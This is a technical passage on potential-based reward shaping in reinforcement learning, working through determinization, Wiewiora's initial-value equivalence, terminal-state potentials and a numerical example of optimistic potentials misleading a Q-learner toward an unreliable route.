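The gap also depends on what happens after a failure. A route of five steps that each succeed half the time has an optimistic distance of 5. The expected time is 10 steps if a failure leaves the agent in place, but 62 if every failure sends it back to the start. If a failure can trap the agent permanently, the expected time is infinite, so the probability of reaching the goal at all matters first.

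### Two ways to simplify an uncertain model

In planning research, determinization means replacing actions that have uncertain outcomes with actions that have certain ones. One method keeps only a single outcome of each action, usually the most likely one. The other, all-outcomes determinization, turns each possible outcome into a separate action, so the planner can choose the outcome it wants. P4P's distance is the length of the shortest path under all-outcomes determinization, restricted to safe states.

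For example, suppose an agent is beside a lever and five reliable steps from an exit. Pulling the lever takes the agent straight to the exit with probability p and otherwise does nothing.

| Chance that the lever works | Expected time with the best policy | Distance, most likely outcome only | Distance, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

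When the lever works 40% of the time, pulling it most likely does nothing, so the most-likely-outcome model contains no shortcut. The model gives a distance of 5, although an agent that keeps pulling the lever gets out in 2.5 steps on average, so this distance is not always optimistic. When the lever works 1% of the time, leaving out the shortcut gives exactly the right distance, while the all-outcomes distance is a fifth of the true value.

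Deleting outcomes can also remove the only way out. If there were no other exit, the most-likely-outcome model would contain no path out, yet the agent would escape after 100 pulls on average. Helmert and Keller advise against using single-outcome distances as general guides because they can overstate the true distance and make a solvable state look unsolvable.

The all-outcomes distance from a state s never exceeds E(s), the expected time to the goal under the best policy. Helmert and Keller's proof uses the fact that an average cannot be smaller than the smallest number in it. The best action takes one step and leads to states whose expected times average E(s) − 1, so at least one of these states has an expected time of E(s) − 1 or less. The same argument applies from that state, and repeating it gives a sequence of moves that each reduce the expected time by at least 1. The sequence must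 therefore reach the goal within E(s) moves. Every move in it is possible, so it is a path in the all-outcomes model, and the shortest path in that model cannot be longer.

In a task with a single reward of 1 at the goal, no policy can collect the reward in fewer steps than the optimistic distance d. The potential γᵈ⁻¹ is therefore never below a state's optimal value, which makes it admissible.

### A planner that ignored probabilities and won

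Planners have relied on simplified models for over two decades, and their competition results show when this works. In 2004, the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition set problems in which actions could go wrong. Most entrants reasoned explicitly about probabilities, but the winner, FF-Replan, did not. As Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe in *FF-Replan*, the program removes all probabilities from the problem and passes the result to FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty. It then follows FF's plan until it reaches an unexpected state, and makes a new plan from there.

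The winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. Yoon and colleagues later tested an all-outcomes version on the same problems, with 30 trials per problem. The table shows how many trials each version completed on five of the problems.

| Problem | What can go wrong | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering boxes (15 cities) | A truck sometimes reaches the wrong city | 30 | 30 | 30 |
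| Air travel | Every action needs many tries to take effect | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving with few spare tyres | A flat tyre without a spare ends the trip | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moving two disks at once may ruin the puzzle | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding blocks | A block may destroy the table or another block | 3 | 5 | 0 |

In the air travel problem, the step that completes an action has a very small chance of success. The most-likely-outcome version therefore assumed the step would fail, found no plan and solved nothing. The all-outcomes version assumed the step would succeed, kept repeating it and succeeded every time. Its optimism did no harm there because repeating the step was the only way to make progress.

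The all-outcomes version did well when a failure only caused a delay, but both versions struggled when a failure could be final. Yoon and colleagues attribute the overall success partly to the competition, since most of its problems did not involve the full difficulty of uncertainty. Still, on the problems of the 2006 competition, the all-outcomes version succeeded more often than the official winner in eight of nine categories. Röger and Keller report in *F6. Determinization-based Algorithms* (2018) that the winner of every probabilistic track up to 2018 used determinization in some form.

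### The problems that defeat it

In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) called a problem probabilistically interesting if a planner cannot simplify it in this way without losing something important. A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), explains their conditions informally. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choice of action must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end, a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal, and the agent must be able to lower its chance of ending up there by choosing a different action.

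In their smallest example, a person is on a roof and the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. In the most-likely-outcome model, the climb always succeeds because success has a probability of 60%. In the all-outcomes model, the planner can choose success. With either model, the planner chooses the climb because it is the shorter plan.

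The tyre problem has the same structure. One route has spare tyres along the way and the other has none. A plan in which no tyre goes flat never uses a spare, so the spares don't affect which route the planner chooses.

One way to fix the roof problem is to keep all the outcomes but assign greater distances to unlikely ones. Each outcome with probability p gets a distance of −log p, so the climb has a distance of −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has a distance of zero. Adding these distances along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the plan most likely to work at the first attempt. This solves the roof problem but fails on many others. Reliable steps add no distance, so the number of steps in a route no longer matters, and a failure that the agent can retry counts as much as one that kills it.

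Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, note that an all-outcomes model always produces a plan with some chance of reaching the goal if one exists, but that plans from simplified models can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. As a compromise, they propose a planner that treats some outcomes as normal and the rest as exceptions, and prepares for a limited number of exceptions in each run. Preparing for even one flat tyre would give the spares some value.

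Little and Thiébaux's conditions are too narrow for judging a shaping reward. They concern the chance of reaching the goal, so the two-route example with expected times of 12 and 6 steps would not count as interesting, because neither route has a dead end and an agent with enough time reaches the goal by either. Taking the slower route still hurts a learner with a limited number of training steps. FF-Replan may have had a similar problem on the 2006 block-stacking problems, which have no dead ends. Its all-outcomes version averaged 73 actions in successful trials, while a planner that solved every trial averaged 37. Some of that difference may come from FF itself, which does not guarantee shortest plans.

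### Replanning compared with learning

FF-Replan and an agent with an optimistic potential start with the same mistaken assumptions about the environment, but they respond differently to failure. After an unexpected result, FF-Replan can immediately make a plan from the state it has reached. But it doesn't learn from the failure, because it simplifies the problem only once, before acting, and stores the action it has chosen for each state. In the two-route example, it would retry the unreliable step until it worked, and would do the same on every later trip. Röger and Keller warn that a planner of this kind can get stuck in a cycle.

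An agent with a fixed potential doesn't need to replan, because every state already has a potential. But the potential never improves, so the bonus for approaching the unreliable step stays the same however often the step fails. Each failed attempt still slightly lowers the agent's Q-values for the short route, and with enough experience of both routes the agent will come to prefer the long one.

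Prost, which won the competition in 2011 and 2014, is a closer parallel to reward shaping. It uses a simplified model only to guide a wider search, and Röger and Keller point out that the search can overcome the model's weaknesses. But Prost has the probabilities, so it can find out that a route is bad by simulating it. A reinforcement learner has to find this out through real attempts, each of which uses up training time.

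## How a potential changes what the learner tries

How many attempts an agent wastes on a bad route depends on how the shaping reward changes its value estimates. Wiewiora described this effect exactly for Q-learning by comparing two agents in the same environment. One receives a potential-based shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward, but the initial values in its Q-table are higher by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. Given the same experience, the two agents make the same choices.

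### Why shaping amounts to a different starting table

Write Q for the table of the shaped agent and Q' for the table of the unshaped one. At the start, Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s) by construction. Suppose this still holds at some later point, when both agents take action a in state s, receive the reward r and arrive in s'. The unshaped agent corrects its entry by α times this error:

r + γ max Q'(s', a') − Q'(s, a)

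Now replace each Q' with Q plus the potential. Φ(s') is the same for every action in s', so it can come out of the maximum:

r + γ max Q(s', a') + γΦ(s') − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The two potential terms equal the shaping reward that the shaped agent receives, so both agents have the same error. Each update therefore changes both entries by the same amount, and the initial difference of Φ(s) between them stays the same throughout training. If s' ends the episode, both agents count its future value as zero, and the proof then needs Φ(s') = 0.

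Suppose the agent moves right from the top-row maze cell with potential 0.6 to the cell with potential 0.8. The shaped entry goes from 0 to 0.012. The unshaped entry goes from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6) = 0.612, which is still 0.6 higher than the shaped entry.

Adding the same number to all of a state's entries changes neither their order nor the differences between them. Greedy and ε-greedy agents therefore choose as before, and so do softmax agents, whose action probabilities depend on those differences. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to SARSA and to versions of these algorithms that update several recent entries at once. Bahrpeyma cautions that it fails for agents whose choices depend on the absolute level of the values. Müller and Kudenko add that it fails when the potential changes during training, although *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language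 Model Guidance* (2026) points out that policy invariance can survive such changes. The result therefore fails for P4P whenever it estimates the size of its bonus during training.

Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) reached a matching conclusion with a different method in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They measured how easily an agent that explores through random deviations can discover that its current policy is not the best. When the agent stores its values in a table, this measure depends on the rewards only through each policy's total return, so potential-based shaping does not change it. They attribute the practical success of shaping to optimistic or pessimistic starting values.

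Bonuses that don't come from a potential can hinder exploration for a long time. In one grid, a trail of small rewards leads to the wrong corner. Once an ε-greedy agent has learned to follow the trail, the number of episodes it needs to find the goal grows exponentially with the length of the path. Experience confirms those rewards because they are part of the task, whereas a potential adds only a starting estimate, which experience can correct.

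### Attraction fades and avoidance lasts

Each update replaces a fraction α of the old entry, so after n updates the starting value keeps a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, this weight is 35% after ten updates and about 1% after 44. The real correction is slower, because each update also uses the estimate for the next state, which may still depend on the potential. An entry that the agent never updates keeps its starting value.

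In a state the agent has not visited, the potential raises the entries for all actions equally, so it favours none of them until the agent has tried one. If that action leads to a state with a higher potential, its entry usually rises above those of the untried actions, and a greedy agent repeats it. If the new state has a lower potential, the entry usually falls and the agent tries another action.

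Attraction tends to correct itself, because the agent keeps returning to the same states, and each visit replaces some of the potential's influence with experience. When the agent avoids a state, it rarely gets the experience that would correct the avoidance. For example, an ε-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 picks a given avoided action about once in 40 visits. If a detour begins with three such actions in a row, the agent takes all three in about 1 in 64,000 attempts until its preferences change.

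The shaping bonus can favour an unlikely step over a reliable one. Suppose the step from the cell with potential 0.6 to the one with 0.8 works on only one try in ten, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A success earns +0.12 and a failure earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.06, so the average bonus is −0.042. A reliable step to the neighbour with potential 0.4 earns −0.24 every time. Den Hengst and colleagues claim that an unlikely path does little harm because the agent seldom observes it. The attraction does weaken as success becomes rarer, as they argue, but even a step that never works earns −0.06, which is still a better bonus than the reliable step's.

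The agent is therefore less drawn to the unlikely path when it rarely gets through, but it is no less inclined to avoid the alternatives. If a reliable detour starts in the cell with potential 0.4, the agent may neglect that detour even though it hardly ever completes the other path. Repeated failures lower the entries for the unreliable step, so the detour can eventually look better. How soon this happens depends partly on whether the potentials are above or below the true values, which is why admissibility matters.

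The learner takes longer to correct a larger potential. In *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, Grześ (2010) multiplied the bonus by factors from 0.1 to 10,000 in three undiscounted tasks where every step gave a reward of −1. The agents learned with SARSA, and the potential was based on straight-line distance.

| Task | Quality of the potential | Effect of a larger bonus |
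|---|---|---|
| Chain of 64 states | Nearly perfect | Faster learning, with no harm even at 10,000 |
| Maze with some walls | Fairly good | Best at 2, worse at higher values |
| Maze where straight-line distance leads into a dead end | Poor | Very long early episodes at 50 and 100; at 10,000 the agent could not reach the goal in a reasonable time |

Starting values can explain the last result. In a dead end where all the entries are about equally inflated, each step lowers an entry by roughly α times the step cost, which is at most 0.1 in these tests. The time needed to correct the error therefore grows in proportion to the bonus. Scale had almost no effect in P4P's grid test, but the potentials there pointed in the right direction, so the agent had no such error to correct.

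### Progress and the per-step term

The shaping reward splits into two parts:

F(s, s') = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The bracket measures progress. Khabibullaev and Dandekar call the rest the per-step term, because the agent receives it on every step, even when it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. Since γ − 1 is negative, this term penalizes the agent where the potential is positive and rewards it where the potential is negative. The term is usually small compared with the progress part, but it grows with the potential's magnitude and can outweigh progress on long routes.

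Grześ worked this out for a chain with 16 steps to the goal and γ = 0.9. The potential rises by 1 with each step towards the goal. It starts at 0 in the positive version, and it starts at −16 and reaches 0 at the goal in the negative version. The table gives the bonus for moving between two neighbouring cells in either direction.

| Steps left to the goal | Positive, forward | Positive, back | Negative, forward | Negative, back |
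|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 16 and 15 | +0.9 | −1.0 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Between 10 and 9 | +0.3 | −1.6 | +1.9 | 0 |
| Between 7 and 6 | 0 | −1.9 | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| Between 2 and 1 | −0.5 | −2.4 | +1.1 | −0.8 |

With the positive version, a step towards the goal earns a negative bonus once the potential exceeds γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 here. A step back still earns less, so the agent correctly ranks the actions it has tried. But a correct step looks worse than an untried action, so the agent tries the alternatives before repeating the correct step. P4P's potential has the same form, so with γ = 0.95, as in its grid test, the bonus for a correct step turns negative after 19 saved steps, whatever the value of c.

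With the negative potential, when the agent is far from the goal, steps in both directions earn a bonus, and the agent may then repeat whichever it tried first. Grześ tested this with γ = 0.95 and a reward of −1 per step. On a chain of 32 states, agents with the negative potential learned faster than agents with the positive one. On a chain of 40, the agents with the negative potential did well for about 200 episodes, and then their episodes grew much longer. On longer chains they did not learn the task at all.

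A step back from a cell n steps from the goal earns a bonus of 0.05n − 0.95, or 0.05n − 1.95 after subtracting the step cost. This is above zero when n is greater than 39, which explains the threshold. On longer chains, a step in the wrong direction can therefore earn more than the starting Q-value of zero. Raising all the starting Q-values, for example to 100, let the agents reach the goal again.

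Grześ also tried removing the per-step term by using only Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the bonus. Positive and negative potentials then worked equally well, even on a chain of 128 states. But this version loses policy invariance. Over an episode, the agent receives extra reward for each state it passes through, in proportion to that state's potential, so it can increase its total reward by staying in states with high potentials. In the maze with the dead end, agents with this bonus got trapped in a corner.

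### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant k to the potential of every state except the end states changes the bonus for an ordinary step by −(1 − γ)k and the bonus for the last step by −k. The discounted changes add up to −k in every episode that reaches an end state, regardless of its length, so the optimal policy doesn't change. But the equivalent starting table is higher by k everywhere, which affects how the agent explores.

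Müller and Kudenko analysed the first update of an entry. Suppose all entries start at Q₀ and an ordinary step has the reward r. The first update raises the entry if r + F + γQ₀ is greater than Q₀, which means:

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

For the potential to guide the agent well, a first attempt at an action should raise that action's entry if it leads to a higher potential and not otherwise. If Q₀ is too high, every first attempt lowers its entry, and the agent has to try all the actions whether or not they lead to a higher potential. If Q₀ is too low, every first attempt raises its entry, and the agent keeps repeating whichever action it tried first. This is why agents in the earlier example, with V* as the potential, failed to converge from starting values of 1 and −1. With that potential, the best action has a shaped reward of zero and all others have less, so the ideal starting value is just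 below zero.

Changing the starting values is difficult when a neural network estimates them, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They in effect add k = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀, which removes r and Q₀ from the condition. The equivalent unshaped agent then starts with the value r/(1 − γ) + Φ(s) in each state. The first term is the return of an agent that never reaches the goal, so any rise in potential tends to look like an improvement.

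They tested the shift on a 25-by-25 grid with γ = 0.95, using potentials based on the number of moves to the goal. When the only reward was at the goal, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the agents with the matching shift learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

Shifting the potential by a constant cannot give every small step a bonus with the correct sign. With positive potentials, a rise smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ still earns a negative bonus. Müller and Kudenko therefore used potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that the size of each rise grows in proportion to the potential.

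In this grid, the potential was a perfect guide. The matching shift makes an agent repeat the first step it finds towards a higher potential and drop other actions after a single try, which saves time if the potential is right. If the potential points to an unreliable step, the same setting should make the agent avoid the detour more strongly. Müller and Kudenko did not test that case, but their analysis implies that the settings that help most when the potential is good also make the agent more dependent on it.

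### What happens at end states

In his thesis, Grześ suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step of an episode. This only moves the problem one step earlier, because the states just before the end can also have misleading potentials. He later settled on a potential of zero wherever an episode ends.

Under the zero rule, an end state has a potential of 0, so the bonus for entering one from state s is γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s). If Φ(s) is negative, the agent earns a positive bonus for entering any end state, including a fatal one. The next table compares two potentials that differ only by a constant, in a task that starts ten steps from the goal, with γ = 0.99. The first four rows are for an agent halfway to the goal.

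| Step | Φ = −d/10 | Φ = 1 − d/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | +0.104 | +0.094 |
| Staying in place | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| Away from the goal | −0.094 | −0.104 |
| Into a fatal state | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Last step into the goal | +0.1 | −0.9 |

With the negative potential, dying earns almost five times the bonus of a step forward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated a similar gap for their lava grid, where a step into the lava halfway to the goal earns about +0.5 and the best step forward about +0.12. They correctly predicted that this would increase deaths early in training.

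In its starting table, the equivalent unshaped agent has an estimate of −0.5 for the cell next to the lava. Death has a value of 0, which is higher than −0.5, so the first death raises the estimate for the action that caused it. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. Only the task reward differs, and an agent that has never reached the goal has not experienced that difference.

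A positive potential penalizes death, but it also penalizes the last step into the goal. If the goal is worth 1, the agent in the table receives only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on arrival. This does not change the optimal policy, but it weakens the signal that the agent has succeeded.

Grześ sets the potential to zero in any state where an episode stops, including one where time runs out, though the same state can keep its usual potential in other episodes. When each step in Müller and Kudenko's grid had a reward of −1, the matching shift made the potentials strongly negative, around −20 when Q-values started at zero, so the change to zero when time ran out gave agents a large bonus. Some agents learned to move back and forth into the cell where an earlier episode had stopped, and never learned the task in the time available.

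Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the usual potential when time ran out. Their task has a limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, so this can change an episode's discounted return by at most about 4% of the largest potential. That seems an acceptable trade-off for not rewarding an agent for running out of time, provided the learning algorithm also treats the episode as unfinished.

### Neural networks and policy-gradient methods

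When the learner stores its value estimates in a table, the estimate for an action in a state changes only when the agent tries that action there. With a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The estimate for a state the agent has never visited can therefore drift from its starting value, as Müller and Kudenko point out. The effect of a misleading potential might fade there without a visit, or spread to states that look similar.

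The algebra in Wiewiora's proof still holds if the unshaped agent adds a fixed Φ(s) to its network's output. The proof does not show that shaping is equivalent to pretraining the network to output Φ, since the two networks would have different weights and generalise differently. Wiewiora left continuous states to future research, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks in general.

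Shifting the potential still affects learning in practice. Müller and Kudenko trained deep Q-networks on two standard control tasks and varied b, the amount a shift adds to the reward for each ordinary step. In Cart Pole, an agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step. It learned faster than without shaping when b was zero or negative, but had almost no success when b was positive. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1 until the car gets up a hill. Only b = 0 and b = 1 gave reliable solutions, and b = 1, which exactly cancels the step penalty, did better.

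Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of reading it off a table of Q-values. In PPO, the method that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, a second network called the critic estimates V(s), and the agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if it turned out better than the critic estimated. For a single step, the difference is:

r + F + γV(s') − V(s)

If the critic's estimates are lower by Φ in every state than they would be without shaping, the potentials cancel and the advantage estimate is unchanged. A new critic has not yet learned to subtract the potential, so the bonus influences the policy at first, and this influence fades as the critic improves. Similarly, a tabular learner's initial values affect what it tries until visits correct them.

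The correction depends on the critic's input. In the MiniGrid experiments, both networks received observations of only a small area around the agent, while the potential depended on the agent's position in the whole grid. Two places could look the same but have different potentials, so the critic could not always subtract the right amount. Some of the bias may therefore persist however long the agent trains.

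The size of the bonus also matters more in a network than in a table with ε-greedy choices. Larger errors change the network's weights more, and Bahrpeyma notes that the potential can determine the size of these changes before the agent has found any task reward. This may partly explain why the size of P4P's bonus mattered more in the bank than in the grid.

Many implementations also rescale rewards during training according to how much they vary, so a large bonus shrinks the task reward. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's task, the per-step term of the shortest-path potential can total about 3.2 over an episode in which the agent runs out of time near the start, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. Reaching the goal is worth at most 1. They suspected this bonus rewarded some agents for going in loops, but shifting the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty did not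 stop the loops.

A changing potential, which P4P can have, complicates training for deep Q-networks because they learn from a store of past transitions, many of which date from earlier versions of the potential. If the store keeps the original bonuses, the network trains on a mixture of old and new potentials. Bahrpeyma explains that recomputing both Φ(s) and Φ(s') makes each bonus consistent again, but the values the network is learning then shift whenever the potential changes. Recomputing only Φ(s') is worse, because the potentials no longer cancel along the path. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best.

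## A worked example with a short unreliable route and a long reliable one

The case for P4P's safety during training is that an agent seldom observes an unlikely path, so the bonuses along it have little effect. We can check this numerically in a small invented environment. The figures below are calculated from the published formulas and the Q-learning update, not from experiments, and the environment is far simpler than the tasks P4P is meant for.

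### Two ways out

The agent starts in state S, where it has two actions. One always takes it to a door, state D. In D, the agent can push the door or go back to S. Pushing gets it to the exit with probability 0.02 and otherwise leaves it in D. The other action in S leads into a corridor of five states, L1 to L5, with the exit at the far end. Every step in the corridor succeeds, and the agent cannot turn back. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps earn 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

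The corridor takes six steps from S, so it is worth 0.95⁵ = 0.774. For the door, let V be the value of standing in D and pushing for ever. A push succeeds with probability 0.02, and otherwise the agent faces the same situation one step later:

V = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.95 × V

This gives V = 0.02/0.069 = 0.290. From S, one step earlier, the door route is worth 0.95 × 0.290 = 0.275, about a third of the corridor's value. An agent already in D should go back, which is worth 0.95 × 0.774 = 0.735.

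If a push works with probability p, the value of the door route from S is 0.95p/(0.05 + 0.95p). This exceeds 0.774 only when p is above 0.18, nine times the probability in the example.

On average, the door route takes 51 steps and the corridor takes 6, and the gap grows without limit as p falls. *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler's Problem*, by Eyerich, Keller and Helmert, shows a similar result for planning a journey when snow may have blocked some of the roads. The usual policy of following the shortest path that could be open, however unlikely it is to be open, can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

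### The bonuses under P4P's formula

Suppose the designer's model treats each of these states as a separate game state. The distance from S is 2, so P4P's rule for a known maximum reward gives c = 1/2. The exit has a potential of zero, as Grześ requires.

| State | Optimistic distance | P4P potential | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 0 | 0.774 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.735 |
| L1 | 5 | −1.5 | 0.815 |
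| L2 | 4 | −1 | 0.857 |
| L3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.903 |
| L4 | 2 | 0 | 0.95 |
| L5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The step from S to the door earns 0.95 × 0.5 = +0.475, while the step from S into the corridor earns 0.95 × (−1.5) = −1.425. A failed push earns 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.025, which is only the per-step term that Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe. Going back from the door to S earns −0.5.

As with any potential-based shaping, the bonuses for later steps in the corridor make up for the initial −1.425. But when the agent first updates its estimates in S, it has seen only the bonus for the first step.

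The scale of the potentials is also a problem. Müller and Kudenko derive limits from two requirements: reaching the goal should raise the agent's estimate for the last step, and ending an episode anywhere else should lower it. With a goal reward of 1 and initial Q-values of zero, every potential must then lie between 0 and 1. P4P's rule for c keeps the potentials on the shortest path within this range, but any state farther from the goal than the start has a negative potential. If a time limit ended an episode as the agent moved from L1 to L2, the zero rule would give the agent a bonus of +1.5, three times the total of 0.5 it receives for stepping into the exit.

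The error comes from leaving out the probability that the push succeeds. The correction Klassen recounts would count the push as 50 steps, so the quickest way out of D would be to go back and take the corridor, which takes 7 steps. With the same c, the step to the door would then earn −0.475 and the step into the corridor +0.475.

### The first few choices

Suppose the agent uses tabular Q-learning with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, starting from a table of zeros. If it tries the door first, its estimate for that action in S rises to 0.095, above the corridor's estimate of zero. If it tries the corridor first, that estimate falls to −0.285, below the door's estimate of zero. In both cases, the agent prefers the door at its second choice in S and every later one.

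The agent's experience in D does little to change its behavior. After one failed push, its estimate for pushing is −0.005, so it tries going back, which still has an estimate of zero. Going back incurs a penalty of 0.5 and lowers that action's estimate to about −0.08. The agent then returns to the door, where it would have to fail another 17 times in a row before going back looked better than pushing. When it does go back, it reaches S, where it still prefers the door.

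A purely greedy agent using P4P's potentials would never correct this or find the better route. By Wiewiora's equality, the agent behaves like an unshaped one whose table starts at the potentials. The entries for D start at 0.5 and no reward is negative, so the estimate for choosing the door stays above zero after the first visit. The estimate for the corridor is either zero or −0.285 and cannot change unless the agent goes there, so the agent keeps choosing the door.

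### How long the mistake lasts

An agent with ε = 0.1 still explores in S, where it has two actions and picks the one with the lower estimated value 5% of the time. Suppose its estimate for the door has settled at 0.275, the true value of pushing forever. How many trips through the corridor does it need before its estimate for that route is higher?

Wiewiora's equality makes this easy to calculate. The corridor states start at −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and each has only one action. On every trip, each entry keeps 80% of its old value and adds 19% (0.2 × 0.95) of the next state's entry, except that L5 adds 0.2 for the reward. The estimates for taking the corridor from S develop as follows:

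| Trips through the corridor | With P4P's potentials | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.285 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.819 | 0.000 |
| 15 | −0.417 | 0.047 |
| 20 | −0.075 | 0.152 |
| 25 | 0.217 | 0.297 |
| 27 | 0.312 | 0.357 |

With P4P's potentials, the estimate falls for the first seven trips, even though each one ends at the exit with the full reward. The entry for S depends on the entry for L1, which stays strongly negative until the reward spreads back from the exit. The estimate first passes 0.275 on the 27th trip.

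The agent takes the corridor on 5% of its choices in S, so it needs about 540 choices to make 27 trips. Most of the other choices lead to the door, where the agent stays for about 14 steps on average before it gets out or goes back on an exploratory move. Over the whole period of about 8,100 steps, the agent reaches the exit about 170 times. It would have reached the exit 1,350 times if it had always taken the corridor. With ε = 0.01, the 27 trips would take about 5,400 choices instead of 540.

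These figures treat the door estimate as fixed, but with a constant learning rate the estimate jumps after each success and falls during a run of failures. An agent that never went back from D would make every choice in S just after a success, when its door estimate would average about 0.41. The corridor's estimate would then need 30 trips to overtake the door's. A long run of failures could also let it overtake a few trips early.

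A bonus 200,000 times smaller misleads the agent for almost as long. With c = 2, the corridor needs 29 trips to pass 0.275, and with c = 0.00001 it needs 25. These are the two fixed values from P4P's grid test. The difference is small because, after the first success at the door, real rewards sustain the agent's early preference.

### The same learner without a bonus

An unshaped agent needs 25 trips before its estimate for the corridor passes 0.275. Shaping adds only two, so most of the harm must come from how rarely the shaped agent makes these trips.

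When all estimates start at zero and there are no bonuses, the agent chooses at random in S until one route has a positive estimate. The corridor's estimate becomes positive after six trips. The door's becomes positive after one success and one further visit, but while the agent is also choosing at random in D, only about 2% of visits succeed. In about 89% of runs, the agent completes six corridor trips before its first success at the door. From then on it prefers the corridor and makes the remaining 19 trips almost without interruption. It needs roughly 32 choices in S to make all 25 trips, compared with 540 for the shaped agent.

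In the other 11% of runs, an early attempt at the door succeeds and may draw the unshaped agent to it too. With Q-learning, an agent learns short routes faster because the reward has to propagate back through fewer states. So the door can mislead an unshaped agent, but such an agent usually avoids it, while P4P's potentials lead the agent to it every time.

The comparison favors the unshaped agent because a random walk easily finds the exit in an environment this small. In a large one, even a bonus that points to the worse of two routes could be better than no bonus.

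### Moving the unlikely step to the start

P4P's argument should work best when the unlikely step comes first. Suppose the step from S to D now succeeds with probability 0.02 and otherwise leaves the agent in S, while the door always opens. The door route is still worth 0.275, and the potentials are unchanged.

The agent now earns the +0.475 on only one attempt in fifty. It earns nothing on a failed attempt because S has a potential of zero, so the expected bonus falls to 0.02 × 0.475 = 0.0095. The argument is correct to this extent.

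The step into the corridor still earns −1.425 every time. An agent that has failed to reach D has estimates of zero for both actions, so it soon tries the corridor, and after one trip its estimate for the corridor falls to −0.285. It then goes back to trying the door, which nearly always fails. As the door estimate settles at 0.275, the agent again needs about 27 trips through the corridor, or 540 choices in S.

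However, moving the unlikely step to the start reduces the time those 540 choices take by more than 90%, from 8,100 steps to about 700, mainly because the agent gets more frequent chances to explore. When the unlikely step was at the door, the agent could spend many steps there between one choice in S and the next. Now every failed attempt returns it to S at once, where it has another 5% chance of trying the corridor.

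### Starting from an optimistic value

The same optimistic distances can produce a very different result if the designer converts them into the admissible potential 0.95ᵈ⁻¹, where d is the distance. This potential is too high for S (0.95) and D (1) and equals the optimal value for every corridor state, whereas P4P's potential is too low in every state of the example.

The door still looks better at first, because the step towards it earns a bonus of 0, while the step into the corridor earns 0.95 × 0.815 − 0.95 = −0.176. But now the agent's mistake is to overestimate a route that it keeps trying, so each attempt helps to correct the estimate.

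In the equivalent unshaped table, the estimate for pushing starts at 1. As long as pushing looks like the best action in D, each failure lowers the estimate Q by 1%, to 0.8Q + 0.2 × 0.95Q = 0.99Q. After 31 failures in a row, it is 0.99³¹ = 0.732, just below the 0.735 that going back is worth. The chance that the first 31 pushes all fail is 53%. A success delays the correction only slightly. For example, it would raise an estimate of 0.80 to 0.84, and five more failures would undo that.

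This simplifies what happens in D, since the estimate for going back also starts at 1 and has to fall. A real agent would go back and forth between the two states, spreading its failures over several visits. Even a purely greedy agent, with no random exploration, would still switch to the corridor after enough failures at the door, because the estimate for that route starts at 0.95 and never drops below its true value of 0.774.

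Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that either changing the initial values or penalising every action is enough to keep a learner with no prior knowledge from needing an exponentially long search to find the goal.

Eyerich and colleagues tested a related use of optimism in their road problem. One of their planners simulates many journeys before each decision. They improved it by starting each option with 20 invented journeys, all at the optimistic cost, which real simulations gradually outweighed. Anything from 5 to 80 invented journeys worked about equally well, but the results were significantly worse with none or only one. The planner knew the probabilities and could simulate failures without travelling, so it could correct its optimism more easily than a learner that has to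 try a real door.

A designer could also make P4P's potential admissible by adding 2.31 to it everywhere except at the exit. This raises L1 to its true value, but it also raises D to 2.81. By the same calculation as before, the estimate for pushing would then take about 134 failures to fall to 0.735, instead of 31. The agent would no longer depend on random exploration to find the corridor, but it would waste more time at the door first.

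### When the claim about rare paths holds

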